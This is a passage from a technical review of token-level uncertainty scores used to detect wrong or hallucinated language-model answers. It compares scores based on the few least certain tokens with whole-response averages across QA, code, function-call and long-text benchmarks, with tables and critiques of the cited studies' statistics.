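| 15 | 0.5548 | 0.5798 | 0.6351 | 0.6946 |
| 20 | 0.5533 | 0.5757 | 0.6326 | 0.6905 |
| 25 | 0.5533 | 0.5738 | 0.6324 | 0.6866 |
| All 128 | 0.5707 | 0.5967 | 0.6256 | 0.7046 |

The AUPRs were:

| Tokens kept | Log-probability | Entropy | LogTokU | DisAAD |
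|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6734 | 0.6946 | 0.6943 | 0.7848 |
| 5 | 0.6785 | 0.7010 | 0.7185 | 0.7868 |
| 10 | 0.6751 | 0.6945 | 0.7178 | 0.7808 |
| 15 | 0.6747 | 0.6908 | 0.7189 | 0.7756 |
| 20 | 0.6746 | 0.6914 | 0.7177 | 0.7764 |
| 25 | 0.6727 | 0.6899 | 0.7199 | 0.7765 |
| All 128 | 0.6720 | 0.6924 | 0.7253 | 0.7848 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that a small subset of tokens, such as five or ten, performs comparably to the whole response and even slightly better. The best number of tokens, K, gives a higher AUROC than all tokens by 0.003 for log-probability, 0.008 for entropy, 0.011 for LogTokU and 0.006 for DisAAD. The single most uncertain token never has a higher AUROC than the full set, but its AUPR is very slightly higher for log-probability and entropy. For LogTokU, AUROC is highest with ten tokens, but AUPR is highest with all 128.

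The results also don't support Cui and colleagues' 20% rule, which keeps about 25 tokens of a 128-token response. Using K = 25 instead of all tokens lowers the AUROCs of log-probability, entropy and DisAAD by 0.017 to 0.023, and raises only LogTokU's, by 0.007. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, 25 was the best K and five was among the worst. The experiments differ in their questions, models and graders, so it's hard to say which difference is responsible.

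The AUROCs of log-probability and entropy fall steadily between K = 5 and K = 25, then recover when all 128 tokens are counted. If extra tokens only diluted the signal, the AUROCs should be lowest with all 128. The confident tokens may therefore carry some information, for instance because the model's uncertainty is slightly higher on every token when its answer is wrong. The pattern could also be due to chance.

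### Whether the differences exceed sampling error

Cui and colleagues say they tested each dataset on 800 randomly chosen samples. If they had drawn a different 800, the AUROCs would have come out slightly differently. A standard formula approximates the standard error of an AUROC A, given w wrong answers and r right ones:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (wr)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 400 wrong answers, 400 right ones and an AUROC of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.018. For an AUROC of 0.57, it is about 0.020. The split on BioASQ was probably less even, but a 65–35 split changes these figures only slightly.

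If each AUROC came from its own set of 800 answers, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be about 0.026, more than twice the largest gain in the table. But this is too pessimistic, because all the scores apply to the same answers. A sample that happens to contain many easy cases will tend to raise both AUROCs, and the luck partly cancels out when we subtract one from the other. If the two sampling errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is:

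SE × √(2(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, the standard error is about 0.008, so LogTokU's gain of 0.011 would still be less than two standard errors. With ρ = 0.98, it is about 0.004, and the same gain would be fairly convincing. The correlation may well be high, since the most uncertain tokens count in both scores, but it can't be calculated from the published AUROCs.

To settle this with a paired test, one could draw 800 answers at random from the original 800, allowing repeats, compute both AUROCs, and do this thousands of times to see how often the top-K score stays ahead. Cui and colleagues report no such test and give no error estimates for the sweep. They give ± values for their main results, ranging from 0.024 to 0.041 for the four scores on BioASQ with LLaMA2-70B, but don't explain what these values measure.

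Choosing the best of six values of K after seeing the results also exaggerates the gain, because the best value does well partly by chance. But K = 5 does better than counting all tokens for all four scores, which is some evidence of a real effect. This evidence is weaker than four separate experiments would provide, because all four scores are tested on the same answers.

The gains may not matter much, because the hypothesis requires only that a few tokens predict wrong answers about as well as all of them. Five of 128 tokens seem to do so here. However, log-probability and entropy are only slightly better than chance on this dataset at every value of K, so discarding tokens can't lower their performance much. DisAAD would be a better test because its AUROC is around 0.70, but its all-token result may be a mistake.

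By the same formula, Ma and colleagues' largest gain, 0.107 for LogTokU, is too big to be chance. If they used most of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the standard errors are similar, and the gain is about four standard errors even without allowing for pairing. The gain of 0.022 for log-probability is much less certain.

### The token score matters more than K on BioASQ

In Cui and colleagues' data, changing the token score from log-probability to DisAAD improves the AUROC much more than choosing the best K. The change in score raises the AUROC from 0.571 to 0.705 with all tokens, a gain of 0.134, and by 0.137 with five tokens. Choosing the best K instead of using all tokens adds at most 0.011.

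However, DisAAD changes both the formula and the model. Another of Cui and colleagues' tables can be used to separate the two effects, because it includes log-probability and entropy scores that seem to come from the proxy. The table has these scores even for GPT-4, whose logits they could not access. On the same BioASQ task, the results suggest the following breakdown.

| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after | Gain |
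|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best K instead of all tokens (log-probability, LLaMA2-70B) | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.003 |
| Take log-probabilities from the proxy instead of LLaMA2-70B | 0.571 | 0.648 | 0.078 |
| Use DisAAD's formula instead of log-probability (proxy) | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.056 |

The last two gains are approximate because it is unclear how many tokens some of the figures are based on, but both are many times larger than the gain from choosing K. For answers by Qwen3-32B, however, entropy from the proxy did better than DisAAD's formula on BioASQ (0.687 against 0.657) and TriviaQA (0.713 against 0.694).

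Most of the proxy's success seems to come from having a small model reread the answer rather than from the imitation training. On TruthfulQA, a LLaMA3-3B without that training scored LLaMA2-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.802 for the trained version.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, K mattered far more. With LLaMA2 13B, switching from entropy to LogTokU raised the AUROC by 0.073 at K = 25 but by only 0.003 with all tokens. A study that compares token scores at a single K can therefore overstate or understate how much better one score is than another.

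### Inconsistencies in the DisAAD results

DisAAD's AUROC (0.7046) and AUPR (0.7848) are the same to four decimal places whether it counts one token or all 128. For this to happen by chance, the two scores would have to rank the answers almost identically, yet the results for five to 25 tokens are all different. Most likely, someone copied one pair of figures into the wrong column. If the all-token figures are wrong, we don't know whether discarding tokens helps or hurts DisAAD.

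The main results for BioASQ also seem to mix different values of K:

| Score | AUROC in the main results | Matching entry in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.5707 | All tokens |
| Entropy | 0.5967 | All tokens |
| LogTokU | 0.5898 | One token |
| DisAAD | 0.7046 | One token or all tokens |

None of these figures matches DisAAD's AUROC of 0.687 at K = 25, the value in the sweep nearest to the 20% that Cui and colleagues say they used throughout.

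The mismatch is unfair to LogTokU, whose AUROC is lowest with one token. In the main results, LogTokU does slightly worse than entropy (0.590 against 0.597), but it does better when both use all tokens (0.626 against 0.597). Using all tokens also shrinks DisAAD's lead over LogTokU from 0.115 to 0.079, though DisAAD would still come first on this task.

In a smaller discrepancy, DisAAD's AUPR is 0.7874 in the main results but 0.7848 in the sweep, which may be a typing error. Publishing the token scores and grades for each answer could resolve all of this.

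### A sweep over reasoning traces

Pathak and colleagues wanted to know whether models reason well when they are most confident. They had nine open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, write 16 reasoning traces for each problem in six benchmarks covering mathematics, science and common sense. To measure confidence in a trace, they averaged the probabilities of the least probable 10% of its tokens. This is a top-K score with K set to 10% of the trace's tokens, except that it averages probabilities instead of surprisals, so a high value means high confidence. The tokens can come from anywhere in the trace, whereas sliding-window methods score runs of neighbouring tokens.

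They chose 10% after trying cutoffs from 5% to 40%, using two measures of how well confidence separates correct traces from incorrect ones. One is the difference in average confidence between the two groups. The other, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), divides that difference by the typical spread within the groups:

SNR = (mean confidence when correct − mean confidence when incorrect) / √(average of the two variances)

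The SNR is the same kind of quantity as the separation in the previous section's signal model. An SNR of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 if both groups are normally distributed with equal variances.

For each cutoff, Pathak and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the SNR and the difference in confidence over the 54 combinations of model and benchmark. Both averages were highest at the 10% cutoff, at 1.498 for the SNR and 0.081 for the difference in confidence. They were nearly as high at cutoffs from 5% to 15% and fell steadily beyond 15%. Pathak and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution by high-probability tokens.

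Taking absolute values is a serious problem because it hides negative SNRs, which mean that the model was more confident in its incorrect traces. If the SNR is 1 on one benchmark and −1 on another, the average absolute SNR is 1, but a detector that treats low confidence as a sign of error would work on the first benchmark and do worse than chance on the second. In Pathak and colleagues' detailed results, the SNR is negative for 24 of the 54 combinations, including all six benchmarks for Phi-4 and all six for Gemma-7B. The peak at 10% could therefore partly reflect stronger signals in the wrong direction.

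The detailed SNRs are also implausibly large. Their average absolute value is about 3.8, not 1.5, and one of them is 18.5. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the SNR is at least 5.97 on five of the six benchmarks. With SNRs that large, correct and incorrect traces would hardly overlap in confidence, so almost all of the model's most confident traces there should be correct. Even if every confident trace on the sixth benchmark were wrong, the average accuracy would be about 83%, but Pathak and colleagues report 77.1% for the most confident 10% of this model's traces. The detailed figures may use a different scale from the formula, in which case their signs are more informative than their sizes.

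The sweep also stops at 40%, so it can't show whether the lowest 10% is better than the whole trace. The decline may not continue past that point. On BioASQ, the AUROCs for log-probability and entropy fell as K grew, then recovered when all tokens were counted.

Some low-probability tokens are poor indicators of whether an answer is correct. Pathak and colleagues found that the most frequent low-probability tokens included words such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", which suggest doubt, but also "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", where the model had several good ways to continue. They describe low probability at words like "Okay" as normal in all the models.

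In practice, repetition can also dilute a score based on a fixed share of the tokens. In one trace, Phi-4-Reasoning had to work out how many pages a day someone reads if a 249-page book takes three days. It correctly answered 83, then repeated phrases such as "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. The repeated tokens were easy to predict, and the trace's confidence score was higher than those of about 96% of the other traces.

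In a later check, Pathak and colleagues compare the lowest 10% with the whole trace and find a rank correlation of 0.983. This correlation is between rankings of *models*, not of traces, so it is weaker evidence that the two measures are interchangeable than it may seem. For each of nine models, they took the most confident 10% of traces, had GPT-4o-mini grade the quality of the reasoning, and averaged the grades. They then ranked the models by this average. When they measured confidence by the mean log-probability of the whole trace instead, the ranking was the same except that Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 swapped third and fourth place. One such swap among nine models gives a correlation of 0.983.

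The result shows that the ranking of models barely depends on which tokens the confidence measure uses. The two measures may still pick out different traces, because different traces can have similar average quality. They may also differ in how well they detect wrong answers, since the grades are for the quality of the reasoning, and a trace can reach the right answer through poor reasoning. Even a measure that ignores token probabilities, the share of a model's 16 traces that reach the same final answer, gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.80 with the original.

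## Benchmark comparisons of the least certain token with whole-response scores

Few studies vary K. Most compare only the two extremes: a score based on the single least certain token and a score that averages over all tokens. These comparisons cover many more tasks than the sweeps over K, and the better score varies by task.

### An early comparison on single sentences

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compared two scores for each sentence, the average and the maximum uncertainty of its tokens. The sentences came from 238 Wikipedia-style articles about people, written by GPT-3. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them.

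| Score | AUPR for detecting false sentences | AUPR for detecting true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Useless score | 0.730 | 0.270 |
| Average surprisal | 0.832 | 0.540 |
| Maximum surprisal | 0.875 | 0.505 |
| Average entropy | 0.807 | 0.521 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.858 | 0.503 |

Maximum token uncertainty was better at detecting false sentences, and average uncertainty was better at detecting true ones. Both results are possible because detecting false sentences means ranking the most uncertain first, while detecting true ones reverses the order. A sentence with one extremely uncertain token was very likely to be false, but a sentence was less reliably true when the model was fairly confident in its least certain token than when average confidence was high.

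Each score covered only one sentence, so there were few confident tokens to lower the average uncertainty and few chances for a harmless token to be highly uncertain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about long responses. Manakul and colleagues' own method, which checks a sentence against other articles that the model writes on the same subject, did better than all four scores, with an AUPR of up to 0.934 for false sentences.

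### How Lowest Span Confidence works

Lowest Span Confidence (LSC), a method by Qiao and colleagues, is a compromise between scoring only the least certain token and scoring the whole response. It finds the pair of neighbouring words with the lowest average probability and uses the negative logarithm of that average as the risk score. Words are split at spaces, so a comma stays attached to the word before it. If the response is a single word, LSC uses that word's average probability.

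Suppose a model writes "She studied law in Montpellier" and splits the city's name into three tokens.

| Word | Token probabilities | Word average | Average with the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| studied | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| law | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Montpellier | 0.10, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.66 | – |

The lowest pair is "studied law", with an average probability of 0.35 and a risk of 1.05. The minimum token probability is 0.10, at the start of "Montpellier". If she studied medicine in Montpellier, LSC locates the error and the minimum does not. But LSC probably points to the wrong place if the error is the city. Once a model has written the first piece of a name, the remaining pieces are often easy to predict, and they raise the word's average even when the name is false.

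Qiao and colleagues tested LSC on seven benchmarks with models from four families: Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Mistral. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Models from all four families answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA require models to recall facts from memory, while SQuAD and CoQA include a passage containing the answer. Models from three of the families also answered HotpotQA questions, which require several pieces of information. The last two benchmarks, RAGTruth and FELM, consist of longer texts in which people have marked the errors.

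### Short answers

On TriviaQA, the least certain token and the whole-response mean do about equally well for three of the four models. On SQuAD, the least certain token is far better. These are the AUROCs when an answer counts as correct if its text embedding is similar enough to a reference answer's:

| Model | TriviaQA, perplexity | TriviaQA, minimum | TriviaQA, LSC | SQuAD, perplexity | SQuAD, minimum | SQuAD, LSC |
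|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.826 | 0.388 | 0.752 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.832 | 0.836 | 0.822 | 0.336 | 0.545 | 0.673 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.799 | 0.785 | 0.836 | 0.627 | 0.773 | 0.800 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.894 | 0.642 | 0.753 | 0.804 |

Results on CoQA are similar to those on SQuAD: perplexity has an AUROC of 0.323 for Llama-2 and 0.304 for Qwen2.5. The minimum beats perplexity in 14 of the 16 combinations of four datasets and four models. On average, LSC beats perplexity by 0.178 and the minimum by 0.047.

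Perplexity's AUROC of 0.388 is strange because it is well below 0.5, which means perplexity tended to be lower for the answers marked wrong. If the passage had only made the model confident about everything it wrote, perplexity would be uninformative and its AUROC would be about 0.5. Qiao and colleagues don't explain the result, but the most likely reason is that their graders penalise long answers.

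Suppose a model answers the question "In what country is Normandy?" with the single word "France", at a probability of 0.6. The mean surprisal is 0.51. If it instead writes "Normandy is in France", with a probability of 0.95 for each of the first three words and still 0.6 for "France", the mean surprisal falls to 0.17. Both answers are correct, but Qiao and colleagues' second grader requires a ROUGE-L F1 of at least 0.5, and the longer answer gets only 0.40. This grader fails every answer more than three times as long as the reference, even if it is correct. Perplexity then looks worse than chance because it gives low uncertainty to wordy, correct answers that the grader marks wrong.

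Several other results fit this explanation. Mean token entropy, which is also an average over the whole response, has an AUROC of 0.348 for Llama-2 on SQuAD. Graders of both these types also made mere length look like a good uncertainty score in Santilli and colleagues' experiment. And among the scores for which Qiao and colleagues report a correlation with length, those that rise most with length tend to do best on short answers:

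| Score | Correlation with word count, correct answers only | Average AUROC on the four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.08 | 0.621 |
| Least certain pair of adjacent tokens | 0.20 | 0.775 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.22 | 0.752 |
| LSC | 0.28 | 0.799 |
| Least certain word | 0.43 | 0.807 |

Because of the correlation, an LSC threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers also flags 71% of the correct answers in the longest quarter, compared with 30% in the shortest.

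TriviaQA uses the same graders, but its questions come without a passage. More of the answers marked wrong are presumably real errors, so the graders' bias matters less. Using token count as an uncertainty score on SQuAD, or grading the answers with a language model, would test the effect of this bias directly, but Qiao and colleagues do neither. They do use a language-model judge for one model's answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. LSC has an AUROC of only 0.518 there, against 0.615 for the minimum. This is a single test on a hard dataset, but it is a reason to doubt that LSC's large lead on SQuAD and CoQA comes mainly from detecting errors.

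The SQuAD results are therefore weak evidence that a few tokens predict wrong answers better than the whole response does. TriviaQA is a fairer test. On it, the least certain token does about as well as the mean, except for Mistral, where it does better by 0.091. On HotpotQA, the least certain token does better than perplexity for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 but worse for Gemma-2.

### Longer texts

RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data that language models wrote from source material. Qiao and colleagues used Llama-2 models to score 899 of these responses, 411 of which contain a hallucination. FELM has 847 responses about world knowledge, science, recommendations, reasoning and mathematics. For FELM, the researchers used Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 to calculate the probability of each token in a response, although another model may have written it.

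The following table includes the short-answer datasets for comparison. The FELM figures are averages over the five subjects and three scoring models.

| What the score uses | Short answers | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain token | 0.752 | 0.428 | 0.490 |
| Least certain word | 0.807 | 0.375 | 0.565 |
| Two least certain words, anywhere | 0.820 | 0.437 | 0.584 |
| Least certain pair of adjacent words (LSC) | 0.799 | 0.587 | 0.596 |
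| Least certain three adjacent words | 0.781 | 0.599 | 0.602 |
| Least certain four adjacent words | 0.764 | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| Least certain five adjacent words | 0.748 | 0.616 | 0.615 |
| Least certain sentence | 0.687 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| All tokens, perplexity | 0.621 | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| All tokens, mean entropy | 0.614 | – | 0.632 |
| All tokens, energy | 0.563 | – | 0.649 |

On RAGTruth and FELM, the two sets of longer texts, the least certain token does worse than perplexity and slightly worse than chance. Widening the window from one word to five steadily lowers the AUROC on short answers and raises it on RAGTruth and FELM. The score based on the two least certain words anywhere in the response is nearly a top-K score with K = 2, except that it uses words instead of tokens and averages probabilities. This score does best of all on short answers but worse than chance on RAGTruth.

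Scoring adjacent pairs helps on RAGTruth because a confident neighbour keeps the pair's average probability from falling much below 0.5, which limits the risk from a single harmless uncertain token to about 0.69. Two uncertain words in a row can raise the risk much further. In one response, Llama-2 falsely stated that France "opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War". The pair "opposed Indian" had a risk of 5.89, which put the response at the 99.9th percentile, while perplexity put it at the 39.5th. When Qiao and colleagues replaced the ordinary average of each pair with a geometric mean, which a single near-zero value can pull close to zero, the AUROC on RAGTruth fell from 0.587 to 0.383.

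The least certain token was also a poor guide to where the errors were. Of the 411 hallucinated responses, only 1% had their least certain token inside a passage that annotators had marked, while 25% had at least one of their three least certain tokens inside such a passage. If all three tokens were equally likely to fall in a marked passage, the second figure would be about 3%, so the very least certain token seems unusual. It may often be a word near the start of the response, where the model had many other ways to begin. In one case, LSC selected the harmless phrase "Based on" with a risk of 0.69, a score that an extremely unlikely word followed by a predictable one would produce.

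LSC does no better than chance on two of RAGTruth's three tasks. Its AUROC is 0.624 on question answering, but 0.503 on summaries and 0.487 on descriptions of data. Its combined AUROC of 0.587 may partly reflect differences between the tasks. Most of the data descriptions must contain hallucinations, because perplexity has an AUPR of 0.751 on them despite an AUROC of only 0.258. A score that simply gave these descriptions higher risk than the other responses would therefore do well on the combined set. Qiao and colleagues also compared hallucinated responses with clean ones from the same task and scoring model and of similar length. LSC gave the hallucinated response the higher risk in 52.3% of 8,142 pairs, only slightly better than chance. A score based on the two least certain words did so in 43.4%.

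Mean token entropy and energy, which both use the full next-token distribution at each position and average over the response, do best on FELM. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits at a position, averaged over the response. Like LogTokU, it depends on the absolute size of the logits. Energy has the highest AUROC on FELM but the lowest of any score on Llama-2's SQuAD answers (0.227), so the FELM result is weak grounds for recommending it generally. LSC's small lead over perplexity on FELM depends on giving the five subjects equal weight. When all 847 responses are pooled, perplexity leads LSC by 0.582 to 0.565, and the least certain token falls to 0.445.

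Another limitation of FELM is that one model scores text written by another, so the probabilities partly measure how the scoring model would have phrased things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with *SelfCheckGPT*. It probably hurts the least-certain-token score most, since one unfamiliar turn of phrase is enough to lower the minimum. The problem also affects Qiao and colleagues' test on 2,699 translations from English to Thai, where perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.697, LSC 0.687 and the minimum only 0.599.

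### Function calls

In the study by Ye and colleagues, the least certain token usually did worse on function calls than both the mean and the sum. This may be surprising, because function calls are short and highly structured, and a single wrong argument can make the whole call fail.

The benchmark has four basic tasks. In the simple task, the model has one function available and must call it once. In the multiple task, it must choose between several functions. In the parallel task, it must make several calls to one function, and the parallel-multiple task requires both. Some mixtures also include unanswerable requests, where the model should make no call. The table shows AUROCs averaged over eight models, ordered by how well the number of tokens alone predicts errors.

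| Task | Token count | Maximum surprisal | Mean surprisal | Summed surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| All four, plus unanswerable | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Simple, plus unanswerable | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Parallel-multiple | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Simple | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Simple and multiple | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
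| Multiple | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Simple and parallel | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Multiple and parallel-multiple | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The mean beats the maximum by 0.02 to 0.06 wherever token count has an AUROC of 0.58 or less. The maximum beats the mean only in the last two rows, where token count predicts errors best. This is consistent with how the scores change with length, since the maximum tends to rise in longer outputs and the mean tends to fall. When longer outputs are more often wrong, the maximum gains an advantage that has little to do with finding the wrong token.

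The individual differences are small. The typical standard error for a single model is 0.045 to 0.065 on the basic tasks and 0.020 to 0.039 on the mixtures, and the mixtures reuse the same requests. But the pattern is fairly regular, with the sum doing best in every row except the first, where it trails the mean by 0.01. The sum uses every token and also rises with length.

### Code

Programs gave the least certain token its most convincing wins. *Functional Entropy* covers 1,055 Python problems, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL problems, with code from three Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, and an SQL query if it gave the same output as a reference query. These are the average AUROCs over the five models:

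| Language | Mean surprisal | Minimum token probability | Mean entropy | Peak entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.704 | 0.752 | 0.717 | 0.776 |
| Java | 0.597 | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.651 |
| SQL | 0.613 | 0.644 | 0.615 | 0.676 |

The mean-surprisal column is based on a length-normalised probability, which ranks programs in the same order as mean surprisal. The entropy columns are approximate because they use only the most likely tokens at each position.

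The minimum beats the mean in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, and peak entropy beats mean entropy in 14. Peak entropy is probably the better version of the score because it doesn't depend on which token the model generates. With greedy decoding, as here, the generated token has a surprisal of 0.69 whether the model splits its probability equally between two tokens or gives one token 0.5 and spreads the rest over many others, but entropy is higher in the second case.

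Grading by tests avoids the length problem that affects SQuAD, because a correct program passes however long it is. But longer programs may still be wrong more often, because harder problems probably need longer programs. The minimum token probability also tends to fall as programs get longer. *Functional Entropy* reports neither token count nor summed surprisal as a score, so it's unclear how much of the minimum's advantage comes from length. The study also tests only scores based on the single least certain token or the whole response, and a score based on the ten most uncertain tokens might do better than either.

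Methods that sample ten more programs and ask a language model which ones are equivalent did better still in most cases, with AUROCs between 0.826 and 0.867 on Python. The least certain token is therefore attractive mainly when generating more programs would be too slow or expensive.

### Broad benchmarks of uncertainty methods

Two larger studies compare many kinds of uncertainty score, but they mostly test different ways of using *all* the tokens. Vashurin and colleagues evaluated Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. They grouped the responses by length and calculated the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

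| Length in characters | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

All three scores get much worse as responses get longer. Dilution may be one cause, which would favor scores that use fewer tokens, but sequence probability, which is equivalent to the sum of surprisal, also declines even though it doesn't average anything. Longer responses also come from different tasks, so the decline may have as much to do with translation and mathematics as with length. Long responses aren't inherently hard to assess, since a method that samples several responses and measures how far they entail one another had a ratio of 0.64 for the shortest group and 0.63 for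 the longest.

The study does compare an average with a maximum when scoring individual claims. Models wrote biographies of 100 people in four languages, and GPT-4 divided the texts into claims and checked them. The AUROCs of perplexity and maximum token entropy differed by no more than 0.04 in any of the five tests, and neither was consistently higher. A claim contains few tokens, so its average and maximum have less room to differ. The two measures also use different token scores, surprisal for the average and entropy for the maximum.

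Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on TriviaQA, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and Python problems (HumanEval). When models answered without showing their reasoning, the sum and the mean did about equally well on TriviaQA, with average AUROCs of 0.684 and 0.691 over four small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. On GSM8K, the sum did better, with 0.572 against 0.510 for the mean. However, the models got very few of the GSM8K problems right without showing their reasoning, and the standard errors for individual models are as high as 0.055.

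The same study includes a score called MaxTokProb, which is easy to mistake for the minimum token probability. On HumanEval, its AUROC for Qwen3-4B is exactly 0.5 in every resample. This would happen if the score were the highest token probability, since nearly every program contains a token with a probability of almost 1. The study is therefore not evidence about the least certain token.

### How far length and format explain the split

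The table orders the tasks from those that most favour the least certain token to those that most favour mean surprisal. Each figure is the AUROC of the minimum token probability minus the AUROC of mean surprisal, averaged over models.

| Task | Minimum minus mean |
|---|---|
| CoQA, short answers from a passage | +0.219 |
| SQuAD, short answers from a passage | +0.208 |
| Natural Questions, short answers from memory | +0.078 |
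| Python | +0.049 |
| Java | +0.044 |
| SQL | +0.031 |
| HotpotQA, answers combining several facts | +0.020 |
| TriviaQA, short answers from memory | +0.019 |
| Function calls, four basic tasks | −0.03 |
| RAGTruth, texts based on source material | −0.045 |
| FELM, open-ended answers | −0.083 |
| Translation into Thai | −0.099 |

Length seems to explain much of the upper half of the table. Whether the longer responses *within* a task are the ones marked wrong matters more than whether the task's responses are long or short overall. On SQuAD and CoQA, the graders probably create the link between length and error. On code, longer responses may really be wrong more often. In Ye and colleagues' function calls, where length only weakly predicts errors on each basic task, the minimum's advantage disappears.

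The lower half needs a different explanation, because programs can be as long as the texts in RAGTruth and FELM. One plausible reason is that programs have to follow strict syntax, which leaves fewer places where the model is uncertain for harmless reasons. An uncertain token in a program is then more likely to mark a decision that affects the result. In prose, almost every sentence could continue in several good ways, and the least certain token in a long text usually occurs at one of these points. The improvement on RAGTruth and FELM from averaging a few neighbouring words fits this account, but no one has tested it directly, for example by having people label the least certain tokens in programs and in prose as harmless or not.

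Length and format also do not explain the differences between models on the same task. On the Python problems, switching from mean surprisal to the minimum raised the AUROC from 0.580 to 0.762 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it from 0.729 to 0.705 for GPT-4o.

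## Choosing tokens by meaning or position instead of uncertainty

In Qiao and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth, the least certain token of a hallucinated response was almost never inside a passage that annotators had marked as false. Perhaps no small set of tokens is enough to detect such errors, or perhaps a small set is enough if it isn't chosen by uncertainty. Several methods instead select or weight tokens by their meaning or position in the response.

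### Harmless uncertainty

A correct response can contain uncertain tokens for many reasons. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025), a version of the LogTokU paper, notes that punctuation is one of them.

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes two other harmless kinds of uncertainty. A model writing a biography may be uncertain whether to give the person's year of graduation or field of study next, or whether to write "art" or "painting". Neither kind of uncertainty makes the text less likely to be true. But if the model is uncertain whether the field of study was painting, acting or sculpture, a factual mistake is likely. Surprisal and token entropy don't distinguish between these three kinds of uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*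 (2026) points out that uncertainty about phrasing raises mean token entropy just as uncertainty about the answer does.

Uncertainty is also harmless when a question has several right answers. If a model splits its probability equally among N of them, each has a surprisal of ln N. That is 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten, even though every answer the model could give is right.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how much this matters. The researchers took questions with several right answers and had GPT-5 write two versions of each, which people then checked. One version has a single right answer, while the other accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Five models answered 539 questions of each kind. The table shows the average prediction-rejection ratio (higher is better).

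| Score | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (ranks like summed surprisal) | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 |

The models were about equally accurate on both versions and wrote responses of similar length, so neither accuracy nor length explains the drop. Methods that compare several sampled answers also got worse, because a model that knows several right answers will give different ones each time. For Qwen2.5-14B, however, seven of the 16 methods did slightly better when there were several right answers. The study doesn't include a score based on the least certain token, but such a score would probably have the same problem, because the token where the right answers diverge is likely to be among the most uncertain.

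### Weighting tokens by relevance

Duan and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of harmless tokens with a method called SAR, short for Shifting Attention to Relevance. It removes each token from the response in turn, and a separate model scores how similar the text is with and without that token, from 0 to 1. The token's relevance is:

R = 1 − similarity

SAR then divides each token's relevance by the total for the response, so that the weights w add up to 1, and computes a weighted average of surprisal:

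TokenSAR = Σ w × surprisal

The paper's example question is "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" In a hypothetical comparison, one model correctly answers "density of an object" but is uncertain at "of", while another wrongly answers "weight of an object" and is uncertain at "weight". The numbers are invented, and the similarities are the same for both answers.

| Token | Similarity after removal | Weight | Surprisal, right answer | Surprisal, wrong answer |
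|---|---|---|---|---|
| density / weight | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| of | 0.98 | 0.025 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| an | 0.98 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| object | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both answers have the same mean surprisal (0.90), maximum surprisal (3.0), and top-K score for every K, but TokenSAR is 0.29 for the right answer and 2.32 for the wrong one.

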